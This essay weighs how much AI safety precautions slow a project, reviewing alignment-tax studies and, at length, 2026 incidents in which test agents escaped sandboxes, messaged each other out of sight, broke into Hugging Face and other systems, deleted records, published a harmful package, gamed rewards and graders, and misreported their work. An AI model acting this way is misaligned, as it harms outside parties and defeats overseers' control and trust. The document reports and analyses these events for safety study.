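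The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Hastings-Woodhouse had predicted that competition would undermine such commitments. The panel noted that the four companies had also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their AI between 2024 and 2026. These reversals bear on Yudkowsky's requirement of a commitment to the common good, although people disagree about whether working with a democratic government's armed forces violates it.

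The 2025 grades could be too low for a secretive company, because the reviewers relied on public material and on a survey that three of the eight companies didn't answer. One of the index's six areas is information sharing, whereas Yudkowsky wants projects to reveal as little as possible about how their AI works. A company could satisfy both by publishing its safety tests and keeping its code and methods secret. The Future of Life Institute also wants the index to pressure companies through their reputations, which gives it a reason to emphasise failures but doesn't make the grades wrong.

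### Can a standard that everyone fails be useful?

In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that there were "literally zero projects" a researcher could join to serve the common good. A moderator of the forum that published his list agreed that no existing AI company was adequate, but wanted to know which approaches were workable under current conditions. If every company fails the standard, researchers can't use it to choose a job, nor can governments use it to decide which project to support.

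The levels below "adequate" help a little, and Yudkowsky used them to compare companies. He thought that DeepMind was ahead of OpenAI on several of the six requirements, but that OpenAI was doing better safety research. He guessed that DeepMind might have a chance if it kept its research private, improved its security, gave control to trustworthy people and somehow acquired alignment mindset.

But he also doubts that small improvements to a bad project are worth much. In the dialogue about the drone company, Coral says that good advice multiplies a project's odds of success rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, a fivefold improvement still leaves them at 200,000 to 1. The same improvement would raise a project's chance of success from 1% to about 5%, or from 15% to 47%.

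The objection is therefore strongest if one shares Yudkowsky's pessimism. Someone who thinks the best existing company has even a 1% chance should care whether it improves its security or gives its safety team more authority, because four percentage points matter a lot when the alternative is a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million should look for a different project or try to delay them all. The six requirements don't show which of these people is right, since Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to turn a project's performance on them into a probability.

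## How much do safety measures cost in current AI systems?

AI companies don't publish full accounts of their safety spending, but researchers have measured how particular safety measures affect a model's test scores, computing needs and refusal rate. Most of these effects are what Leike calls performance taxes. They range from a loss of half a model's accuracy to a clear gain.

### Early results with language models

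Showing a language model examples before each conversation is one of the easiest ways to improve its behaviour. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's text. In each one, an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers compared models of several sizes with and without these conversations.

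The added text made small models worse on two Python coding tests but improved the two largest models, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, it slightly lowered scores at every model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the added text did, so a loss of a point or two on such a test may mean very little.

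The examples had another drawback, which the test scores don't measure. The models could read only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the examples probably filled more than half of that space. Askell and colleagues freed the space by training each model to behave as if the examples were there. For the two largest models, people chose the version that still had the examples over the retrained one about 53% of the time. The researchers also warned that stronger alignment measures might have larger drawbacks.

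OpenAI's InstructGPT needed a stronger measure, further training on people's ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3. The models took each test both with and without a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After feedback training | Feedback training with original data mixed in |
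|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (SQuADv2), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading (SQuADv2), without | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a text (DROP), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Reasoning about a text (DROP), without | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English, without | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing in the original data helped least on DROP without examples, where the model regained only about 2 of the 14 points it had lost. Part of that loss may be due to style. DROP scores an answer by how closely its words match the expected answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points for a correct answer.

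Only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers resembled the question answering and classification in such tests. Across the kinds of requests customers sent, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks where it was supposed to rely on a given text.

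The final training runs used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a million billion operations a second. Leike's guess of 5 to 20% is higher because it covers the whole development cost, including researchers and the people who rated answers.

InstructGPT had no separate training to make it harmless. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) included such training for Anthropic's models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some paid raters asked the models for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one, so that the model could learn to avoid it. After training, small models scored much lower on average across seven standard tests. Models with 13 billion and 52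 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained no solved examples, and about the same when it did. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without alignment training, and that studying only small models could mislead researchers.

They also found that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. A model trained to predict which answer people would find more helpful did much worse than chance at predicting which was less harmful, and vice versa. Larger models were better at meeting both aims at once. An average test score can therefore rise even though harmlessness training by itself makes the model less helpful.

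### A negative tax in mathematics

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. They compared two ways of training a model to grade solutions to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision gives the grader feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step. They consider process supervision safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas outcome supervision can reward bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

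The researchers had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem, and a grader chose one. On 234 questions from recent exams, the chosen solution was correct 72.9% of the time with process supervision and 63.8% with outcome supervision. Taking the most common answer gave 61.3%. The two graders were trained on different data, so this comparison wasn't entirely fair. In a smaller experiment where only the type of supervision differed, process supervision still did clearly better.

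The better scores required people to judge 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, whereas a computer could check the final answers automatically. Judging each step therefore had a negative performance tax but a positive development tax. The improvement in scores may depend on how difficult the problems are, since an earlier study by Uesato and others found that the two methods did about equally well on primary-school mathematics.

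### Reasoning models

Recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, provide the clearest example of a large loss. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable refusals. In one version, the training examples gave a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by an immediate refusal. In the other, called SafeChain, they gave long reasoning that led to a safe answer.

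They measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked the model 1,000 new harmful questions and counted the harmful answers.

| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
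| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy by about half, so the model did worse on these tests than it had before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 percentage points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the harmful questions, nearly twice the rate before reasoning training.

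Losing capability to safety training doesn't guarantee a safer model. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Both this third model and the model that wrote SafeChain's answers had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what a model would have written anyway.

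On eight powerful chips, the training that caused this damage took only 10 minutes with the short refusals and about 15 with SafeChain. A project could therefore have a large performance tax but almost no delay.

These losses are probably larger than a careful developer would accept. Huang and colleagues trained only on refusals, without the kind of material that had helped InstructGPT recover. SafeChain had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests. The averages are also less precise than they look, because AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% is three more wrong answers.

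"Harmful" also covered some fairly innocent requests, such as one asking for "the f word" in Spanish. A model that refuses this request scores as safer, although many users would just find the refusal annoying. The experiment didn't measure how often the trained models refused harmless questions, so it leaves out a drawback that users would notice.

### Attempts to avoid the loss

Later researchers have tried to keep the refusals without losing the reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several methods. One gives the model safety examples that prompt it to use what it already knows about harm. Another finds the parameters that matter most for reasoning and keeps them fixed during safety training. A third shortens the reasoning in the safety examples, which seems to give a better balance between safety and reasoning,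 although Huang and colleagues' very short examples did the most damage.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes a three-stage method. The model first learns to reason about safety from examples. Its developers then select training questions of moderate difficulty, and finally reward the model for answers they can check automatically. The paper defines the safety tax as how far reasoning performance falls below the original model's, and counts it as zero if performance stays the same or improves. This definition suits a paper about avoiding losses, but it would not show a negative tax like the one Lightman and colleagues found.

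Methods for reducing the alignment tax have lowered it more often than they have removed it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even the better methods left a slight loss in performance. One of the most successful was model merging, which combines the parameters of the model before and after alignment training. Merging takes little extra work once both versions exist.

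### Filters around the model

A company can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, trained on examples generated from a written set of rules. Anthropic reported in a 2025 paper that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 38 extra refusals in every 10,000 requests.

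Their 2026 successor adds much less overhead. It checks everything with a filter that needs little computing and sends only suspicious conversations to one that needs more. Anthropic reported that the new system refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and used one-fortieth as much computing as a simpler version of the same design.

Much of the first system's overhead therefore came from inefficient engineering, and Anthropic could remove it. The remaining refusals affect some people more than others. Refusing 5 requests in 10,000 hardly matters to most customers, but a biologist whose legitimate work resembles weapons research may have made several of those five requests.

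### A geometric account of the tax

The size of the tax varies so much between experiments that a theory of when to expect it would help. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers one based on geometry. A language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model's behaviour safer and that moving it in another makes the model better at some task. Alignment training moves the point only a limited distance, because developers don't want to change the model too much.

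The tax depends on the angle between the safety direction and the ability direction. At 90°, moving the model straight towards safety leaves the ability unchanged. The same move reduces the ability if the angle is larger and improves it if the angle is smaller.

Let *B* be the greatest distance that training may move the point, *C* the change in capability and α the angle. The greatest possible gain in safety, *S*, is

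*S* = *C* cos α + sin α × √(*B*² − *C*²)

Suppose that *B* is 1 and α is 120°, so the two aims conflict moderately. The cosine is −0.5 and the sine about 0.87.

| Change in capability | Greatest safety gain |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.87 |
| +0.5 | 0.50 |
| +0.87 | 0 |

The developer can get 87% of the possible safety without losing any capability, by moving the point at right angles to the capability direction. Giving up 0.25 of capability brings the total to 96%, and getting the last 4% requires giving up another 0.25. In this example, a small compromise on safety preserves a lot of capability. The formula can't determine whether the compromise is acceptable, because the last 4% might be what prevents a disaster.

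Young defines a "tax rate" as the square of the cosine, which is 25% here. It would also be 25% at 60°, even though the most safety-improving move at that angle raises capability by 0.5 instead of lowering it. The tax rate therefore measures how strongly the two directions are connected, but not whether improving safety raises or lowers capability. Young also calls an angle near 0° the hardest case, where gains in safety lower capability almost one for one, but under the formula as printed, the two rise together near 0° and the hardest case is near 180°.

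When there are several capabilities, Young divides the tax rate into two parts. One arises because a model has to represent more things than it has dimensions, so unrelated directions overlap a little by accident. This part shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, unless the number of capabilities grows just as fast. If 200 unrelated capabilities overlap with safety by chance in a space of 4,000 dimensions, they add about 200/4,000, or 5 percentage points, to the tax rate. With 16,000 dimensions, the same 200 capabilities add just over 1 percentage point.

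The other part comes from the tasks themselves and remains no matter how wide the model is. Young suggests that persuasive and manipulative writing may use the same skills, such as guessing what a reader believes. Knowing advanced chemistry may similarly overlap with knowing how to make dangerous compounds. If so, a bigger model won't make it possible to remove the harmful ability and keep the useful one.

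The theory fits Bai and colleagues' finding that small models lost ability while large ones didn't, but so does the simpler explanation that large models learn new behaviour with less confusion. The small loss on Lambada that Askell and colleagues found at every size could be an example of the permanent part or a quirk of that test.

Young ran no experiments and doesn't count the theory's fit with earlier results as evidence, since many theories would fit them. Young suggests testing the theory by measuring the tax on each task in a family of models of different widths and seeing where it levels off. The theory covers only small changes to a model and only the model's average behaviour, and Young expects a larger tax for protection against the worst inputs. The theory also assumes that developers have already found the right safety direction, which could be the longest part of a careful project.

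### Can a careless project always be faster?

Results like Lightman and colleagues' seem to refute Yudkowsky, because a project can hardly fall behind by using a method that works better. His answer, which Coral gives Amber in MIRI's dialogue, is that a careless rival can remove the precautions from any fast, careful method and go even faster.

Suppose a team finds a very efficient way to build a safe system. Some of its work makes the system run, and some checks for failures that ordinary use won't reveal. A rival with the same tools can copy the first kind of work and skip the second, so it can finish at least as quickly, however fast the careful team is. The rival doesn't need to understand which checks matter, since it can drop them one at a time as long as the product still passes its ordinary tests.

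Amber asks whether ordinary bugs would stop careless engineers. Coral answers that the engineers fix the bugs that crash the system in testing, then release it with the faults that appear only when someone looks for them.

The argument is convincing, but it shows only that the careless project need not be slower, which would be true even if the careful project took only one day longer. Coral also gives the 2017 proposition's figure for the delay, which she calls a "very, very optimistic lower bound", but the figure doesn't follow from the argument about copying.

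A company that cared nothing about safety would also have used feedback training, but it could have copied the method without the part that makes a model harmless. Bai and colleagues trained models on helpfulness alone and found it far easier to get harmful answers from them than from models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone is a careless version of the same method, and it doesn't require collecting examples of harmful answers.

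InstructGPT is another example. When asked to write in a biased and offensive way, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3, averaging 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity compared with 0.29. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. A company cutting corners could have sold this version without addressing the problem.

The same applies to process supervision. A careless company would want the more accurate grader, but it could avoid much of the expense of human labels. To make a fair comparison affordable in their smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues used a large grader, already trained on human judgements, to supply labels for smaller ones. A careless company could do this to save money and never check whether the large grader's judgements were sound.

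The two sides make different comparisons. Researchers who report a negative tax compare a model that has had some alignment training with one that hasn't, or a safer training method with a riskier one. Yudkowsky compares a whole careful project with a whole less careful one. Both can use anything that helps them, so a measure with a negative tax gives the careful project no advantage.

If customers insist on a property that also makes an AI safer, a careless project has to spend time on it too, which narrows the gap between it and a careful project. Suppose the careful project would take 30 months and the careless one 18, and customers then demand a level of reliability that the careful project already has but that takes the careless one another 6 months. The gap falls from 12 months to 6, or from 67% of the careless project's time to 25%. The more that safety and usefulness overlap, the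 weaker Yudkowsky's case for 50% becomes.

So far, customers have mostly rewarded visible qualities, such as clear answers and fewer invented facts. They can't tell whether an AI would follow its operators' intentions in untested situations. If useful work comes to depend on that, for instance because customers have AI systems do important jobs unsupervised for months, companies will have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem. But they might settle for an AI that behaves well only when it could be caught misbehaving.

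### What the figures say about development time

Most of these safety measures have no fixed effect on how long a project takes. A filter that uses 23.7% more computing costs a company money, but it needn't delay anything if the company can buy more chips. If AI systems were doing all of a project's research on a fixed number of chips, the filter would make the project take about 24% longer, roughly half the delay that Yudkowsky predicts. The newer filters would add very little time. Huang and colleagues' results don't allow a similar calculation, because they didn't measure whether extra computing would restore the lost accuracy, or how much it would take.

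The experiments also start from existing methods. Training s1.1-32B to refuse took 10 minutes, but researchers had spent years developing the training method, the model and the collection of harmful questions.

The measures with published overhead figures are also skewed toward those with low overhead. Ouyang and colleagues note that companies may not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, so companies tend to use and improve techniques with a low one. The precautions that Yudkowsky expects to add the most overhead, such as transparent components and limits on self-improvement, have no measured figures because no company has built an advanced AI with them. Low figures for current safeguards are therefore good evidence that the customary minimum adds little overhead, but much weaker evidence that the sufficient minimum does.

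Many current safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, are also mainly meant to stop people from misusing an AI, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with an AI whose own aims are wrong. A model could refuse every harmful question in Huang and colleagues' test and still behave badly while carrying out a permitted task. Process supervision comes closer to Yudkowsky's concern because it rewards the reasoning as well as the result, but Lightman and colleagues used it only to grade solutions to mathematics problems, not to train the model that wrote them.

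No one has yet compared how long a complete project takes with and without safety measures. In the experiments, the safe and unsafe versions usually share all the work up to the last stage of training, so the results can't include delays from choosing a different design or stopping to investigate a surprise. Bai and colleagues' helpful-only models come closest to what a corner-cutting rival would build with the same ideas and computers. Comparing their development time with that of the models also trained to be harmless would at least measure the delay from harmlessness training, but only for models that people could test, correct and re-release a week later.

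## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the precautions in use?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and the test should have kept them off the internet. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Both companies then described the precautions they had been using and halted some of their work while they added more. Their accounts show how well the customary minimum precautions worked against capable models, and include a few figures on how much more it takes to go beyond that minimum.

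### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 problems. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off the safeguards that stop its products from helping with attacks, since those would have hidden what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the problems, and some of these may have had no known solution. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They found ways to leave one another messages and to get onto the internet, and they attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might have the solutions. Of the problems they discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

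The sandbox was the main precaution, and OpenAI had tested it, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. Apart from the sandbox, the test had much less protection than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used them on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on this test. It later estimated that the monitors it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The test also ran without ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls, which OpenAI later found could make models over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them.

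OpenAI had also "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the test, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
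| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of the supporting service, and takes it offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in. |

The response to the alert of 27 June is the hardest to excuse. Two weeks before the break-in, responders had worked out that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the test continued. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know that the messages existed or what they meant. Somebody at OpenAI had known enough to worry since late May, but the information hadn't reached the people who could act on it.

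### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup by the outside partner that built the tests had left the internet connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some records. Another broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. The third, Claude Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed.

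Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. US Rep. Casar's office points out in a letter that the earliest of the three incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI's announcement. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

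Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after experiments described in its later assessment. It restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the outside systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. The mistake in the setup is therefore a less complete explanation of the incidents than it first seemed. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about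 30% of the time.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so isolating it better would have meant running a different test.

### What the companies added

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is now the default, whereas in June responders needed a reason to stop the test.

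Anthropic built a filter that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, tell the model what is off limits, and check that the problem has a solution. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.

OpenAI's first round of changes didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models. The escape was much less serious than July's, but it came after the company had spent weeks strengthening its defences and attacking them to test them.

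By November OpenAI had decided on a simpler rule. The responsible approach, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is to train frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out, so that staff can find the gaps first. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Yudkowsky's 2017 list of burdensome precautions included isolation from the internet. OpenAI now uses a version of it for training, though its finished models still work online.

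### What the response cost

Both companies reported how long they stopped particular kinds of work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the effect as "great cost and delays to frontier research". The table includes two measures Anthropic took before it knew about any of the break-ins. An "environment" here is a practice task used in reinforcement learning, together with the software around it.

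| Measure | What it affected | Length | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks | 4% |
| OpenAI's hold, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | At most about 39 days | At most 11% |
| Anthropic's pause, after July | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Not stated |
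| Anthropic's freeze, April | Changes to all its production environments | About a month | 8% |
| Anthropic's rollback, February | Training of Claude Mythos Preview, which had learned to game its rewards | 3 days | 1% |

The 39 days are counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, on the assumption that the hold began then. The company restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The rows can't be added together because the stoppages happened at two companies and some of them overlapped.

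The two-week pause was 4% of a year, much shorter than the delay in Yudkowsky's proposition. If a corner-cutting project took one year, it would take thirteen such pauses to put a careful one six months behind. But for several reasons, the pause doesn't show how much extra time a fully careful project would need.

The pause covered only one kind of training, while other research continued, so it may have delayed OpenAI by less than two weeks. When OpenAI announced it on 18 August, many other workloads still needed stronger security. The new monitors use computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing they watch. Like Anthropic's first classifiers, they could slow a project by about that much if AI models did all its research on a fixed number of chips. That slowdown would be permanent, and larger than the delay from the pause.

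The companies were also filling gaps that a careful project would have filled earlier. Doing so in advance might have been less disruptive than stopping everything in a crisis, but it would still have delayed the work. A careful project would also have stopped at other times, beginning in May. OpenAI's pause was partly a response to evidence that Astra, its next model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, so these two weeks can't be attributed entirely to the break-in.

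The largest omission is open-ended research. Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it was able to resume most of its training after several weeks because it had added ways to detect the behaviour. A project that had to understand the behaviour before resuming training might still be paused.

The precautions also took staff time. In early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. If each of the 150 engineers spent two months on this, their work took 25 person-years, somewhat more than the 20.5 spent proving seL4 correct. Much of the delay was probably to Anthropic's products, which matter less to the 2017 proposition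 than the time needed to develop a more capable model.

In late September, OpenAI also scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quoting the Wall Street Journal. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it lost only the last stage of the work and some sales.

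This loss may not count as safety overhead. Sam Altman said on CNBC that holding the model back was part of the normal course of business, because it would not have been good for users. If he is right, a company with no interest in safety might have done the same. But such a company could also have trained the model just enough that users wouldn't notice the problem, and released it a few weeks later.

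### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case like those Hastings-Woodhouse would require at each checkpoint. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats them as arguments about deploying a system. OpenAI wants to use them during training, when the system is still changing, so an argument that was sound at the start of a run could be out of date before the end.

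According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines deal with three kinds of safeguard:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit the ones that remain. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training stops. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's reasoning, because the model could learn to write reasoning that pleases them.
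- **Containment.** Developers should use versions of the model from the current run to attack the sandbox and every service the model can touch, then close the gaps.
- **Monitoring.** Live monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour, alert somebody on duty and pause the run before it does harm. Developers should store records so that nobody can alter them.

A safety case for one run might therefore make three claims: the model is unlikely to go beyond its task, it couldn't get out if it tried, and somebody would stop it in time if it did. If OpenAI had written such a case for its July test, whoever wrote it would have noticed that there was no evidence for the third claim, because the monitors weren't running. The claim about containment would probably have passed, since OpenAI had tested the sandbox and didn't know about its flaws. Writing a safety case can reveal that a known precaution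 is missing, but is much less likely to reveal a weakness nobody has thought of.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company. Read strictly, they might not have covered the July test, but they would have covered the May training runs in which agents first reached the internet.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November it said it had introduced them, and that each model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. Most of the reviewers are OpenAI's own. Its Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that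 a board of technical experts make these decisions instead, with legal authority to refuse approval.

### Missing basics or unexpected failures?

On one reading, ordinary diligence would have prevented these incidents. OpenAI had suitable monitors but didn't turn them on for one of its riskiest tests. It found the problem in June and let the test run. Anthropic relied on a partner's settings and gave its models false information about them. It believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended.

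The same company had left another basic safeguard off for much longer, though checking whether it was on required no theory of alignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

Other facts fit the overengineering argument that a project can't tell beforehand which part will fail. OpenAI's technical report attributes the break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible problems, agents that wouldn't give up, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. Many of the agents had already found the answers they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that it would also check how they got the answer. It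 is hard to imagine a safety team anticipating this.

Testing didn't give much warning either. Anthropic's checks before release didn't show that Mythos 5 could behave this badly, because no test had combined mixed signs of whether the situation was simulated or real with a problem that had no permitted solution. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day it discovered its part in the break-in, describes how the company paused staff access to another model after failures that its existing tests had missed.

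Anthropic saw danger coming and spent months strengthening its own systems, an effort that involved 150 engineers. It then found that break-ins had happened in tests run by a partner, which the effort had missed. This strongly supports Yudkowsky's doubt that a project can pick the important precautions. However, the precaution Anthropic missed was to check whether a test was connected to the internet. A short list of elementary checks, applied everywhere, would have done more good than additional work on the systems it had already protected.

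Hindsight makes the missing measures look more obvious than they were. OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so its estimate of a day's warning may overstate how well they would have worked at the time. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live filters did catch the behaviour reliably, which is a good reason to use more than one kind of monitor.

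But we can criticise the decision to carry on after 27 June without hindsight, because the responders had the main facts at the time. Ordinary diligence would probably have prevented most of the damage in July, though nobody had a dependable way to prevent the behaviour that led to it. Anthropic has some evidence that careful training reduces this behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards, while Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. However, Anthropic had already put a lot of work into removing such environments, and it still had to flag over 10% of those in use during the April freeze. Some flawed ones got through even after that.

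All of these incidents were recoverable, so they are limited evidence about irrecoverable failures. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials, and OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and locked away its files. Investigators could work out what had happened because the agents had written down their plans. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the automatic graders, but there was little evidence that they tried to deceive people. Almost eight weeks passed between their first reaching the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to shut them down, and they spent that time looking for the answers to a test. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence or pursue any goal beyond the assigned task. Monitors that catch models like these might not catch one that hides its intentions, though the incidents don't show that the companies have built such a model.

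## Could an AI project succeed with only minimal precautions?

The AI agents that broke out in 2026 got past the usual minimum precautions, but OpenAI and Anthropic regained control. An optimist could conclude that a project needn't be very careful as long as it can recover from its mistakes. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended a guarded version of this view, arguing that people have a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries.

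The claim is modest, since it allows for a nearly 90% chance of takeover. Karnofsky meant it as a reply to people who thought only a miracle could prevent disaster and so saw little point in ordinary improvements, not as a reason to relax. He put the burden of proof on them because a takeover is a fairly specific event and his assumptions about safety work leave most of the future unspecified.

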